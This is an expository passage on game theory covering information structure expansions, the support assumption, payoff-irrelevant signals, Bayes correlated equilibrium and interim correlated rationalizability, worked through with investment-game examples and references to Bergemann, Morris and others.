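After a favourable prediction, player 2 stays out, so player 1 does too. After an unfavourable prediction, player 1 stays out, so player 2 does too. If both trusted the columnist, they could both invest after a favourable prediction.

Without a common λ, a signal can move a player's beliefs almost anywhere. Suppose an investor gives the good state probability 1/4, and we want a signal that raises this to 9/10. It is enough for him to think that the signal appears with probability 9/10 in the good state and 1/30 in the bad one, since 1/4 × 9/10 = 9/40 and 3/4 × 1/30 = 1/40. In general, we divide the new belief by the old one in each state and make the signal's probability there proportional to the result. A second signal can take up the remaining probability. The method fails only if the new belief gives positive probability to something the old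 belief gave probability zero, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. Common-prior expansions have the same limit, but they also require the players to agree on how often a signal appears, so a signal that makes this investor 90% sure of the good state can appear in at most 5/18 of cases.

### The support assumption

A player can now expect another player to see a signal that the other thinks is impossible, which causes a problem. Suppose the good state is the only one, and investing costs 1 as before, but joint success now returns 3 to player 1 and only 1/2 to player 2. Player 2 loses money by investing, whatever player 1 does, so he should stay out, and therefore so should player 1.

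Now suppose player 2 sees a light that is either green or red. Player 2 is certain it will be green, and player 1 is certain it will be red. Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for player 2's belief after seeing red, so that belief is undefined. If we write the equilibrium condition without dividing by the probability of the signal, as Bergemann and Morris do, every term for the red light is multiplied by zero, and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which any action satisfies. So there would be an "equilibrium" in which player 2 invests after red, though no belief of his could justify it, and player 1 invests because he is certain of red and expects to gain 2 from player 2's mistake.

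Bergemann and Morris rule this out with a support assumption. For each type tᵢ there is a set Sᵢ(tᵢ) of signals that satisfies two conditions:

- type tᵢ gives positive probability to seeing each signal in Sᵢ(tᵢ);
- no other player ever gives positive probability to player i seeing a signal outside Sᵢ(tᵢ) when his type is tᵢ.

In the example, player 2 gives red probability zero, so red is not in his set, and player 1 must give it probability zero too. Morris explains in his slides that, under this assumption, a player gives positive probability only to those signals of another player that the other player also gives positive probability to. Players can still disagree about how likely those signals are. With a common prior the assumption holds automatically, because all players then give probability zero to the same signals.

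Aumann explained in 1974 why a sensible definition of subjective correlated equilibrium needs something like this. The other remedy, used in his a posteriori equilibrium, is to give player 2 a belief after the red light even though he never expected to see it. We specify a belief about the state and the others' types and signals directly for every pair (tᵢ, sᵢ), rather than deriving beliefs from φᵢ. Player i's action at each pair must be a best response to the belief at that pair. Investing after red loses player 2 money whatever he believes, so he stays out. Player 1 knows this and stays out as well.

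### What happens without the assumption

Listing beliefs directly causes no difficulty when there is only one payoff state, because players have no information about payoffs that the new beliefs could contradict. The actions that can occur in an a posteriori equilibrium are then the correlated rationalizable ones.

If the belief of the pair (tᵢ, sᵢ) need not be related to the belief of tᵢ, extra signals can override what the players knew about the payoff state. Suppose the basic game has a good state and a bad state, and the two investors are commonly certain that the state is bad. Each investor can still see a signal that makes him certain that the state is good and that the other will invest, so both invest. The analyst's assumption that the investors were certain of the bad state then has no effect on his prediction.

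Bergemann and Morris describe the surviving actions as ex post rationalizable. Ex post rationalizability deletes actions in rounds, as correlated rationalizability does, but keeps any action that is a best response to some probability distribution over the payoff states and the others' remaining actions. The procedure does not depend on types, so the same actions survive for every type. In the investment game both actions survive, even for a player who was initially certain that the state was bad.

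To restore the role of the original types, Bergemann and Morris require that a pair (tᵢ, sᵢ) give positive probability only to combinations of a state and others' types that tᵢ already thought possible. An investor who was certain of the bad state therefore remains certain of it. This requirement has the same effect as the support assumption, because any belief that meets it can be derived from a suitable φᵢ by the division described above.

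How much the requirement excludes depends on the type space. In the noisy structure, every type considers every combination possible, so the requirement excludes nothing, and subjective signals could lead an investor who saw b to invest. The requirement matters when the analyst can say that some player has ruled something out. For example, an oil company that drilled a dry well knows there is no oil in that spot, and no later report should persuade it otherwise.

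### Signals that tell a player nothing on his own

The matching signs from the previous section form an expansion of the null structure that leaves each player as ignorant of the state as before. The noisy signals are an expansion of the same structure and do inform him. Bergemann and Morris separate the two cases by looking at the probability that player i sees sᵢ, whatever the others see:

Σ φᵢ((sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) | (tᵢ, t₋ᵢ), θ), summed over all s₋ᵢ.

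The expansion is payoff-irrelevant if, for every player, this sum does not vary with t₋ᵢ or θ, and payoff-relevant otherwise. The sum may vary with the player's own type, which he already knows.

In the matching-signs example, each player's original type is the null type, so the probability of a player's sign can depend only on the state. In state 1 the signs are (+, +) or (−, −) with probability 1/2 each, so player 1 sees + with probability 1/2. In state 2 they are (+, −) or (−, +) with probability 1/2 each, so he again sees + with probability 1/2. The same is true for − and for player 2, so the expansion is payoff-irrelevant.

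With the noisy signals, player 1 sees g with probability 3/4 in the good state and 1/4 in the bad state. These probabilities differ, so the expansion is payoff-relevant.

The investors who compared notes are a less obvious case. Their λ did not depend on the state, but player 1 receives the message g with probability 1 if player 2's type is g and 0 if it is b, so the sum varies with t₋ᵢ and the expansion is payoff-relevant. This classification is right because each player learns something about the state from what the other saw.

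The term "payoff-irrelevant" refers to what a player learns from his own signal, not to the signal's effect on his payoff. In the game that Morris and Ui discuss, the matching signs raised both players' equilibrium payoff from 1/2 to 1. Many authors call such signals "belief-invariant", but Bergemann and Morris use that word for solution concepts and keep "payoff-irrelevant" for signals. In his slides, Morris describes such a signal as noise from the player's own point of view that still allows correlation.

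The condition applies to all the signals a player receives, taken together. Suppose one messenger tells player 1 the result of a fair coin toss, and a second messenger repeats the result if the state is good and reverses it if the state is bad. Player 1 learns nothing about the state from either message alone, but can work it out from both.

### Why belief hierarchies do not change

Bergemann and Morris credit Liu with showing that this formula captures the signals that players can observe without changing their beliefs, or higher-order beliefs, about the state. When a player of type tᵢ sees sᵢ, Bayes' rule multiplies his old probability for each combination of θ and t₋ᵢ by the probability of seeing sᵢ in that combination, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the probability of seeing sᵢ is the same in every combination, the rescaling cancels the multiplication, and his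 beliefs about the state and the others' types do not change.

His first-order belief is therefore unchanged. His second-order belief is about the state and the others' first-order beliefs. The others' signals have not changed their first-order beliefs either, so those still depend only on their original types, and he gives these types the same probabilities as before. So his second-order belief is also unchanged, and the same argument applies to every higher order. (If the φᵢ differ, the argument also uses the support assumption, which ensures that the others have beliefs after every signal he thinks they might see.) The matching signs therefore lead to the same hierarchies as the null structure.

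The converse can fail, but only if the original structure has redundant types, meaning different types with the same hierarchy of beliefs. Suppose player 2's type includes the result of a private coin toss unrelated to the state, and someone tells player 1 the result. Player 2's types that differ only in the result of the toss are redundant. No one's hierarchy of beliefs about the state changes, but player 1's signal depends on player 2's type, so the expansion is not payoff-irrelevant. In a non-redundant structure, different types have different hierarchies, so a player whose hierarchy stays the same must also keep the same beliefs about the others' types.

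Tang (2010), in *The Bayesian Solution and Hierarchies of Beliefs*, proves a related result for the enlarged hierarchies of Ely and Pęski, which include what a player would believe about the state if he learned the other's type. If two type spaces have the same enlarged hierarchies, the correlation in them comes from devices that send the players correlated signals in a belief-invariant way. A lottery that ignores the state is such a device for the null structure, but the matching signs are not, because they change the enlarged hierarchies. So whether a signal counts as harmless correlation depends on how much we include in a hierarchy.

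### Adding signals and garbling them

The statistician David Blackwell had compared information differently, by asking when one signal is at least as useful as another to a single person, whatever decision that person faces. His condition is that someone who sees the first signal could produce the second by adding noise, without knowing the state. The second signal is then a garbling of the first.

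Suppose one investor's signal is correct with probability 3/4, and a careless assistant reverses it with probability 1/4 before passing it on. The assistant's version is correct with probability 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. To go back, we start from a person who has seen only the assistant's version and give him the original signal as an extra one. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities that λ must assign to the original signal being g:

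| Assistant's version | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| g | 9/10 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/10 |

The assistant makes errors at the same rate in both states, so the garbling does not depend on the state, but the expansion's extra signal does because it must supply information that the assistant's version lacks. A person who sees only the original signal is not strictly in an expansion of the weaker structure, because he never sees the assistant's version. But that version would tell him nothing more about the state, so the difference does not matter for a single decision maker.

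Comparing information structures is less simple with several players. If noise can act on the players' signals jointly, a garbling can copy player 2's signal into player 1's. The noisy structure and the structure in which the investors have shared their signals are then garblings of each other, although the investors know more after sharing and behave differently. In their 2011 slides, Bergemann and Morris set out a stricter notion, the non-communicating garbling, in which the probability of a player's new signal can depend on his own old signal but not on anyone else's. Individual sufficiency, their way of comparing information structures in games, keeps this restriction but lets the noise depend on the state.

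### Two questions about the extra signals

An analyst who wants to predict behaviour under unknown expansions has to decide which ones to allow. May the signals tell players something about the state or each other's types, or may they only correlate their actions? And do the players share a prior about the signals? Bergemann and Morris associate a different solution concept with each combination of answers:

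| | Payoff-relevant signals allowed | Payoff-irrelevant signals only |
|---|---|---|
| Common prior about the signals | Bayes correlated equilibrium | Belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium |
| No common prior required | Belief-free rationalizability | Interim correlated rationalizability |

Allowing more expansions can only add possible outcomes, so belief-free rationalizability excludes the least and the belief-invariant version of Bayes correlated equilibrium excludes the most. Interim correlated rationalizability relaxes the strictest case by dropping the common prior, and Bayes correlated equilibrium relaxes it by allowing signals about payoffs. Which of these two excludes more depends on the game. The noisy signals and the matching signs are both common-prior expansions, but only the matching signs are payoff-irrelevant. The columnist example belongs under belief-free rationalizability,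 because his readers learn about payoffs from a prediction that they interpret in opposite ways. In Aumann's zero-sum game, the two players who each expect to win 9 two times in three also disagree about their signals, but both already know the payoffs, so this example belongs under interim correlated rationalizability.

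## Bayes correlated equilibrium: every outcome under a common-prior expansion

An analyst who allows for any extra signals, provided the players agree on how those signals arise, has infinitely many expansions to consider. A signal can take any number of values and depend on the state and the types in any way, and one expansion can have several equilibria. In their 2016 article, Bergemann and Morris proved that the analyst doesn't need to check each expansion, because the outcomes that can occur in equilibrium are the decision rules that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. They call these rules Bayes correlated equilibria.

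### Obedience

A decision rule σ specifies the probability σ(a | t, θ) that the players choose the action profile a when their type profile is t and the state is θ.

A mediator who sees the state and every player's type could carry out a decision rule σ by drawing an action profile according to it and privately telling each player his own action. The rule is obedient if no player can gain by choosing a different action, given his type, his recommendation and the expectation that the others will follow theirs.

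Let π*(t, θ) = ψ(θ) π(t | θ), which is the probability of the state θ and the types t before anyone receives extra signals. Obedience requires that

Σ π*(t, θ) σ((aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | t, θ) uᵢ((aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ Σ π*(t, θ) σ((aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | t, θ) uᵢ((aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ), θ)

for every player i, every type tᵢ, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′. Both sums run over the others' types t₋ᵢ, the others' actions a₋ᵢ and the states θ. (The 2017 article by Bergemann and Morris prints the weight as π*(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ), without the state, but this is a misprint.)

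The weights are the same on both sides. Dividing them by the total probability that type tᵢ hears aᵢ would turn them into his beliefs after hearing it, but would not change which side is larger. If type tᵢ never hears aᵢ, both sides are zero, so the inequality holds.

A recommendation therefore gives a player information as well as advice. Suppose that in the investment game the players start with no information, and the mediator recommends that both invest in the good state and that neither invest in the bad one. A player who hears "invest" knows that the state is good and that the other player will invest too, so he gains 2 by obeying.

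### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that, for any basic game and information structure, a decision rule σ is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if and only if some common-prior expansion of the information structure has a Bayes Nash equilibrium that induces σ. An equilibrium induces σ if, for every type profile t and state θ, the players choose each action profile a with probability σ(a | t, θ), averaged over the expansion's additional signals.

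A Bayes correlated equilibrium σ can be turned into an equilibrium of an expansion by using its recommendations as signals. Let each player's set of signals Sᵢ be his set of actions Aᵢ, let λ(a | t, θ) = σ(a | t, θ), and suppose every player takes the action he receives as his signal. Type tᵢ with signal aᵢ then gives each combination of t₋ᵢ, a₋ᵢ and θ a probability proportional to π*(t, θ) σ(a | t, θ). His best-response condition is the obedience inequality for tᵢ and aᵢ, which holds because σ is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The strategies are therefore an equilibrium, and they induce σ.

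For the other direction, start with an expansion λ and an equilibrium β, and pool the signals that lead a player to the same action. Suppose type tᵢ chooses aᵢ after the signal sᵢ. Since β is an equilibrium, no alternative aᵢ′ is better:

Σ π*(t, θ) λ((sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) | t, θ) [uᵢ((aᵢ, β₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)), θ) − uᵢ((aᵢ′, β₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)), θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over t₋ᵢ, s₋ᵢ and θ. Now add up these inequalities over all the signals sᵢ after which type tᵢ chooses aᵢ. For given t, θ and a₋ᵢ, the probabilities λ of all the signal profiles that lead to (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) add up to σ((aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | t, θ). The total is therefore the obedience inequality for tᵢ, aᵢ and aᵢ′, so σ is a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

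If an action is best after each of several signals, it is still best for a player who knows only that he received one of them. Suppose the null structure is expanded by showing both investors the same pair of noisy signals, and consider the equilibrium in which they invest only after (g, g). They assign the good state probability 1/4 after (g, b) or (b, g), and 1/28 after (b, b). Under the decision rule that this equilibrium induces, an investor in any of these three cases is told only "do not invest", so he assigns the good state probability 7/52 and still prefers not to invest.

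The proof also works if the players randomise. Oyama (2023) proves both directions for players with no prior information in the lecture notes *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*. He multiplies each inequality by the probability that the player chooses the action in question before adding them.

If there is only one payoff state and the players have no private information, σ is a distribution over action profiles, and obedience is Aumann's condition for a correlated equilibrium. His 1987 result is the one-state case of the theorem. With several states, the recommendations can also depend on the state, as the signals in an expansion can.

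### How much investment is possible

Consider a player of some type in the investment game. Let I be the probability that he has this type and hears "invest", and let S be the probability that, in addition, the state is good and the other player invests. He gains 2 with probability S and loses 1 with probability I − S, so obedience requires 2S − (I − S) ≥ 0, or

I ≤ 3S.

In the null structure each player has a single type, and S can't exceed the probability of the good state, which is 1/4. So no common-prior expansion has an equilibrium in which a player invests with probability above 3/4. The mediator can reach this bound by always recommending investment to both players in the good state and doing so with probability 2/3 in the bad state. A player hears "invest" with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4 and succeeds in a third of those cases, so he is just willing to obey. When he hears "do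 not invest", he knows that the state is bad, so he obeys then too.

In the noisy structure the inequality has to hold for each type separately. The probability of seeing g is 24/64, so type g can't contribute more than that. Type b occurs in the good state with probability 4/64, so he invests with probability at most 3 × 4/64 = 12/64. The total is 36/64 = 9/16. The following decision rule reaches each bound:

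| Players start with | Type | Invests in the good state | Invests in the bad state | Overall probability of investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Single type | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Noisy signal | g | 1 | 1 | 24/64 |
| Noisy signal | b | 1 | 2/9 | 12/64 |

Type g hears "invest" in both states, so he learns nothing from it. He gives the good state probability 1/2, and the other player always invests in that state, so he is willing to obey. Type b hears "invest" with probability 4/64 in the good state and 2/9 × 36/64 = 8/64 in the bad one. When he hears it, his chance of success is therefore 1/3, which is just enough for him to obey.

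Without extra signals, the highest probability of investing in equilibrium was 0 for the uninformed players and 3/8 for the players with noisy signals. Allowing for extra signals raises these figures to 3/4 and 9/16. The analyst's prediction is now much less precise, but observed behavior can still contradict it. If players in games like this one invested 60% of the time, he would have to conclude that they hadn't both started with noisy signals, or that he had the payoffs or the prior wrong.

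### Computing the equilibria

The obedience inequalities are linear in σ, since each probability σ(a | t, θ) is multiplied only by known numbers. If two decision rules satisfy them, any weighted average of the two does as well, so the set of Bayes correlated equilibria is convex. The set of Nash equilibria generally is not, because players who randomise independently multiply their probabilities. Never investing is also obedient. Averaging this rule with the ones in the table gives every probability of investing from 0 to 3/4 without prior information, and from 0 to 9/16 with noisy signals.

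Finding the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity, such as the probability of investment, is therefore a linear programme. The noisy structure has eight combinations of a state and two types, each with four action profiles, so there are 32 unknown probabilities. They must be nonnegative, satisfy eight obedience inequalities, and sum to 1 in each of the eight combinations.

Linear programming also provides a way to check the answer. Every linear program has a dual, which is the problem of finding the multiples of the constraints that give the tightest bound. In the argument for 3/4, adding I ≤ 3S to three times S ≤ 1/4 gives I ≤ 3/4, so the multiples are one and three.

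For uninformed players, the possible probabilities of investing in the two states form a triangle. A player who invests with probability p in the good state can invest with any probability up to 2p/3 in the bad one. At one corner, players learn nothing and never invest. At another, they learn the state and invest only if it is good. At the third, the mediator uses the rule that leads to 3/4.

In this game it does not matter whether the mediator persuades both investors at once in the bad state, because investing there loses 1 regardless of what the other investor does. A variation in Bergemann and Morris's survey shows when it does matter. The two states are equally likely, and each of two managers chooses whether to invest. Investing loses 1 in the bad state and earns x, between 0 and 1, in the good state. A manager who invests also gets ε, which can be negative, if the other invests. The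 government wants as much investment as possible.

Let x = 1/2. In the best decision rule for the government, both managers always invest in the good state, so only the bad state is in question:

- If ε = 0, each manager invests in the bad state with probability 1/2, and it makes no difference whether they do so together.
- If ε = 1/5, both invest with probability 7/8 and otherwise neither does. Each expects the bonus whenever he hears "invest", which makes him easier to persuade, so a public announcement is best.
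- If ε = −1/5, each invests with probability 3/10, but never together. The government must advise them privately, because a manager who knew that he was investing alone would know that the state was bad.

The survey's general formula for negative ε is wrong when x + ε is above 1/2. It sets the probability that both managers invest in the bad state to zero, which would require a negative probability that neither invests. Oyama treats this case separately and finds that the managers must sometimes invest together in that state.

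### Earlier definitions

Forges's 1993 catalogue of correlated equilibria for games of incomplete information has five definitions, which differ in part in what the mediator can use. Bergemann and Morris match three of them to a mediator who has no information about the state beyond what the players' types reveal:

- In the Bayesian solution, the mediator knows everyone's type, and the players only have to be willing to obey.
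- In a communication equilibrium, which goes back to Roger Myerson as well as Forges, the players report their types to the mediator. They must be willing to tell the truth and to obey, and must not gain from lying and then ignoring the advice.
- In a strategic-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator can't ask. He gives each player a complete plan, with an action for every type the player might have, and the player looks up his own.

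In the noisy structure all three give the same maximum probability of investing, 3/8. An investor who saw b would assign probability 1/4 to the good state if he learned that the other saw g, and 1/28 if he learned that the other saw b. No advice based on the types can raise this probability to 1/3, so he never invests. At best, investors invest exactly when they see g, which they can do without a mediator. The larger figure of 9/16 depends on signals with new information about the state.

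The Bayesian solution and Bayes correlated equilibrium coincide when the players' combined information determines the state, because a mediator who knows all the types then knows the state. This happens, for example, if the state is a list of the players' costs and each player knows his own. Forges returned to the subject in 2006, and one of the definitions in this line of work also requires that a player learn nothing about the state or the others' types from his advice.

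In the investment game, the rule that reaches 9/16 works if the mediator sees the investors' types but fails if he has to ask for them, even if he knows the state. An investor who saw g and says so is always told to invest and earns 3 × 1/2 − 1 = 1/2 on average. If he claims to have seen b, then in the good state he is still always told to invest, but in the bad state only with probability 2/9. Following this advice earns him 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 2/9 = 8/9, so he lies. The mediator can remove the incentive to lie by giving everyone the advice meant for type b, but then each player invests with probability only 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/9 = 5/12.

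Milchtaich (2014), in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, explains how a message can depend on a player's type without anyone reporting that type. For example, recent weather at sea affects both the price a trawler captain asks and the market supply, so he can infer something about his competitors from it. Firms with different experience may also draw different conclusions from the same public data. Milchtaich classifies mechanisms by features such as whether a player's message depends on his own type and whether it is random. Games of complete information have three classes of equilibrium outcomes. With incomplete information, he finds 14 or 15 classes for correlated equilibrium and between 15 and 17 for communication equilibrium.

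### Is an all-knowing mediator realistic?

The mediator, who knows the state and everyone's private information, is a device for finding out which outcomes are possible. Nobody in an actual market knows this much, but the prediction doesn't rely on such a person, because the theorem is about expansions and its statement includes no mediator. Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, stress that the mediator is a metaphor and that his recommendations stand for the signals the players receive.

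The signals can be ordinary. A rating agency that praises every good project and two out of three bad ones would lead uninformed investors to invest with probability 3/4. In the noisy structure, a bank could reach a probability of 9/16 by requiring a second opinion only from investors whose first report was b. That opinion would have to be favourable in every good case and in two out of nine bad ones. The bank doesn't need to know the state to require it.

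Often there is no actual designer. The survey mentions an economist who wants an upper bound on how much an economy's total output can vary when he doesn't know what producers have learned. He can find it by pretending that someone chooses their information to make output as variable as possible.

The objection is stronger if the analyst knows something about how the extra information arises. If he is sure that an investor's second opinion can't depend on the first report, 9/16 is still a valid upper bound, but it may not be attainable. The objection is also stronger when a real adviser wants to influence the players, because he may be unable to see their types and has to commit to his rule before he learns the state. A government that could change its advice after learning the state would recommend investment in every case, and the managers would stop listening.

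### Other equilibria of the same expansion

A Bayes correlated equilibrium is an equilibrium of some expansion, but that expansion may have other equilibria. In the investment game, every expansion has an equilibrium in which nobody invests. This doesn't matter to an analyst who wants to know everything that could happen, because never investing is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium. But a government that wants to raise investment can't guarantee any by choosing the players' signals.

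In what the survey calls maxmin information design, the designer chooses information to do as well as possible in the worst equilibrium. Laurent Mathevet, Jacopo Perego and Ina Taneva (2020) study how a designer should choose information under different assumptions about which equilibrium the players will play, and use an investment game to illustrate the worst case.

Information can sometimes guarantee investment even in the worst equilibrium if investing pays in some state regardless of what the other player does, as it does for the two managers. Take x = 1/2 and ε = 1/5, and suppose the government announces "invest" always in the good state and with probability 7/8 in the bad one. If each manager expects the other to invest, both are just willing to do so. If each expects the other to stay out, investing earns 1/2 × 1/2 − 1/2 × 7/8 = −3/16, counting the cases without an announcement as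 zero, so both stay out. To rule out the outcome where both stay out, a public announcement must make investing worthwhile even for a manager who invests alone, so the government can announce "invest" in the bad state only with a probability below 1/2.

The government can do better with private signals. Suppose it wants both managers to invest always in the good state and with probability q in the bad one. Whenever it wants them to invest, it gives them two consecutive whole numbers, such as 7 and 8, and tosses a coin to decide who gets the lower one. It draws the numbers from a distribution so spread out that a manager who sees 8 thinks the other is about equally likely to have 7 or 9. It uses the pair 1 and 2 only in the good state.

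A manager with the number 1 knows that the state is good, so he invests whatever the other does. A manager with 2 therefore knows that a manager with 1 will invest. Even if he expects a manager with 3 to stay out, he gets the bonus about half the time. His average payoff is then at least about 1/2 + 1/10 in the good state and −1 + 1/10 in the bad one, so he invests if 0.6 > 0.9q, that is, if q < 2/3. The same argument applies to a manager with 3, then 4, and so on. A manager without a number knows that the state is bad and stays out. The government can therefore get investment in the bad state with a probability close to 2/3 in every equilibrium, compared with 1/2 for a public announcement and 7/8 if it could choose the equilibrium.

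Stephen Morris, Daisuke Oyama and Satoru Takahashi (2024) characterise what a designer can achieve in this way in two-action games where each player has a stronger incentive to take the higher action when others take it. Their condition, sequential obedience, requires an order of the players, possibly random, in which each is willing to take that action even if he expects only those before him to take it. In the example each manager is equally likely to come first or second, which explains the half bonus.

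The managers learn more from the numbers than they would from an instruction to invest, and the proof of the theorem discards such extra information. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, determines when this is harmless for a designer whose judgment of a set of signals may depend on all the payoffs that its equilibria could give him. The designer can restrict himself to obedient recommendations without loss in every game of incomplete information if and only if he judges the signals by their best equilibrium.

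Whitmeyer's main example has two players who each have a target action, which they don't know at first. A coin gives one of them the role of leader and the other that of follower. The leader gets 0 if he chooses his target and −1 if he doesn't. The follower prefers his target if the leader has chosen his own, and the other action if the leader has not:

| | Follower chooses target | Follower chooses other action |
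|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses target | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Leader chooses other action | −1, −2 | −1, 1 |

The leader's payoff comes first. Suppose a designer wants both players to choose their targets and tells each player only his target. A player who doesn't know his role averages over the two, so he gets 0 if both choose their targets or both choose the other action, and −1 if only one chooses his target. Both choosing their targets is then an equilibrium, but so is both choosing the other action. If the designer also reveals the roles, the leader chooses his target whatever the follower does, so the follower chooses his too, and this is the only equilibrium. Revealing the roles removes the bad equilibrium without changing the action that the designer wants from anyone.

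With complete information, a designer who expects the worst equilibrium also loses nothing by restricting himself to obedient recommendations. Players can always ignore their signals and play any Nash equilibrium, so no signals can guarantee him more than his payoff in the worst one. He can get that payoff by recommending the actions of that equilibrium. For designers whose valuation never falls as their payoffs rise, Whitmeyer finds that the restriction is harmless exactly when the valuation is the larger of the designer's worst equilibrium payoff and a number that depends only on his best equilibrium payoff and can't exceed it. One example is the larger of his worst payoff and his best payoff minus a fixed penalty.

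### Games with several stages

Everyone in the investment game acts at the same time. If players act in turn, extra signals can also tell them what others have already done. Makris and Renou give an example in which player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 then chooses L or R without seeing player 1's choice. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

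Even with only one payoff state, the correlated equilibria of this table don't include every outcome that can arise when a player has more information. B is always better than T for player 1, so the only correlated equilibrium is (B, R), with payoffs (1, 1). But if player 2 could see player 1's choice, he would answer T with L and B with R, so player 1 would choose T and both would get 2.

Makris and Renou therefore let the mediator make recommendations at every point in the game, based on everything that has happened so far. In their example, the mediator recommends T or B to player 1 with probability 1/2 each, then recommends L to player 2 if player 1 obeyed and R otherwise. When player 1 hears T, he gets 2 by obeying and only 1 by switching to B, since player 2 would then choose R. When he hears B, he expects 3, the highest payoff in the table. When player 2 hears L, he thinks T and B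 are equally likely, so L and R both give him 1 on average and he is willing to obey. The average payoffs are 5/2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Player 1 can't get more under any expansion, because player 2 can always secure 1 by choosing R.

They prove that, with this definition, the equivalence theorem holds for games with any finite number of stages, so the outcomes of Bayes Nash equilibria under all expansions are again the Bayes correlated equilibria. Their proof adds a dummy player who sees everything and reports it to a mediator, instead of constructing each expansion. The mediator then sends the players the expansion's signals. By an older result of Forges and Myerson for games with mediators, the mediator can send recommendations instead of these signals. The same argument works for stricter kinds of equilibrium in which players must also act sensibly after unexpected events.

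Games with several stages require more care about what counts as an extra signal. In a game with one stage, any joint distribution over states, types and signals that leaves the probabilities of the states and types unchanged is an expansion. An earlier version of *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) shows that this is no longer true when a player's action affects a later state. In its example, a single player chooses 0 or 1 and then receives 1 if the state is favourable, which has probability 1/2 after 0 and 1/6 after 1. He therefore chooses 0 and expects a payoff of 1/2.

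Now suppose he first sees one of two equally likely signals. After one signal, choosing 0 makes the favourable state certain. After the other, choosing 0 makes it impossible and choosing 1 gives it probability 1/3. Averaged over the signals, the favourable state still has probability 1/2 after action 0 and 1/6 after action 1, but the player can now get an expected payoff of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. The signal changes how his action affects the state, so it does more than inform him about the game the analyst described. Makris and Renou therefore allow signals to depend only on what has already happened. Under that restriction, no extra signal can raise this player's expected payoff above 1/2.

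## Signals that only correlate actions

The second opinions that raised investment to 9/16 gave investors new information about the state. An analyst can sometimes rule out signals of that kind without ruling out all signals. Two investors who have read everything available about a project may still follow the same rumours or fashions, which give them no information about the project but affect what each of them does. Such signals are payoff-irrelevant. Like the matching signs, they leave each player's beliefs unchanged but can link the players' actions to each other and to the state.

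### Deleting actions type by type

If the players need not agree on how the signals arise, the possible actions are the interim correlated rationalizable ones. Dekel and colleagues define interim correlated rationalizability (ICR) by repeated deletion, with a separate list of actions for each type. At the start, ICRᵢ⁰(tᵢ) contains all of player i's actions. An action aᵢ survives round n + 1 for type tᵢ if there is a conjecture νᵢ, a probability distribution over the others' actions, the others' types and the state, that meets three conditions:

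- νᵢ(a₋ᵢ, t₋ᵢ, θ) > 0 only if the action of every other player j is in ICRⱼⁿ(tⱼ), so the type expects only actions that have survived so far;
- Σ νᵢ(a₋ᵢ, t₋ᵢ, θ) = pᵢ(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ), summed over a₋ᵢ, for all t₋ᵢ and θ, so the conjecture agrees exactly with the type's interim belief;
- aᵢ gives the highest expected payoff under νᵢ.

The ICR actions are the ones that survive every round of deletion. With finitely many types and actions, deletion stops after finitely many rounds, and every type keeps at least one action because every conjecture has a best response. A player may hold any view about how the others will act, provided it doesn't change his beliefs about the state and their types.

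In the investment game, investing is a best response if the probability of success, meaning that the state is good and the other player invests, is at least 1/3. In the first round of deletion, a player can expect the other to invest whatever happens. In the null structure the probability of success is then only 1/4, so the first round deletes "invest". In the noisy structure it deletes "invest" for type b, who gives the good state probability 1/10, and keeps it for type g, who gives it probability 1/2. In the second round, type g can no longer expect type b to invest. At best, he can expect the other player to invest after g, which makes the probability of success 3/8. This is above 1/3, so the deletion stops. Staying out survives for every type because it is the best response to a player who stays out.

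Under the null structure nobody invests, and under the noisy structure a player invests only if he sees g, which happens with probability 24/64 = 3/8.

None of these conjectures had to make the other player's action depend on the state. In another game from Dekel and colleagues, one does. Two states are equally likely and neither player knows anything more. Player 2 chooses left or right and gets 0 in every case. Player 1's payoffs are:

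| | State 1, left | State 1, right | State 2, left | State 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Down | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

If player 1 expects player 2 to go left in state 1 and right in state 2, up earns him 1. This conjecture gives each state the correct probability, 1/2, and player 2 is indifferent, so both of her actions survive elimination. Up is therefore interim correlated rationalizable (ICR). But player 2 doesn't know the state, so it is not obvious how her action could depend on it.

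### The equivalence with equilibrium

A player may see a signal that depends on the state without telling her anything about it. Bergemann and Morris state the general result that an action aᵢ is ICR for type tᵢ if and only if some payoff-irrelevant expansion has an equilibrium in which tᵢ chooses aᵢ after some signal in Sᵢ(tᵢ), the set of signals she thinks she might see. The players may disagree about how the signals arise, subject to the support assumption. Dekel and colleagues and Liu had proved versions of the same result.

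Given an expansion and an equilibrium β, we show by induction that every action a type takes in equilibrium survives every round. All actions survive round zero. Suppose the equilibrium actions have survived n rounds, and consider a type tᵢ who has seen sᵢ. He has a belief about the state and the others' types and signals. Replacing each signal with the action it leads to under β turns this belief into a conjecture. By the support assumption, he thinks possible only those signals that the other players themselves think possible, so the actions he expects have survived n rounds. Since the expansion is payoff-irrelevant, his signal has not changed his belief about the state and the others' types. Since β is an equilibrium, his action is a best response to this conjecture, so it survives round n + 1.

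For the other direction, we build an expansion out of the conjectures. Once the deletion has stopped, each ICR action aⱼ of each type tⱼ is a best response to some conjecture νⱼ that expects only ICR actions. Let each player's signals be the names of his actions, and let nⱼ be the number of ICR actions of type tⱼ. Player j believes that the signals arise with probabilities

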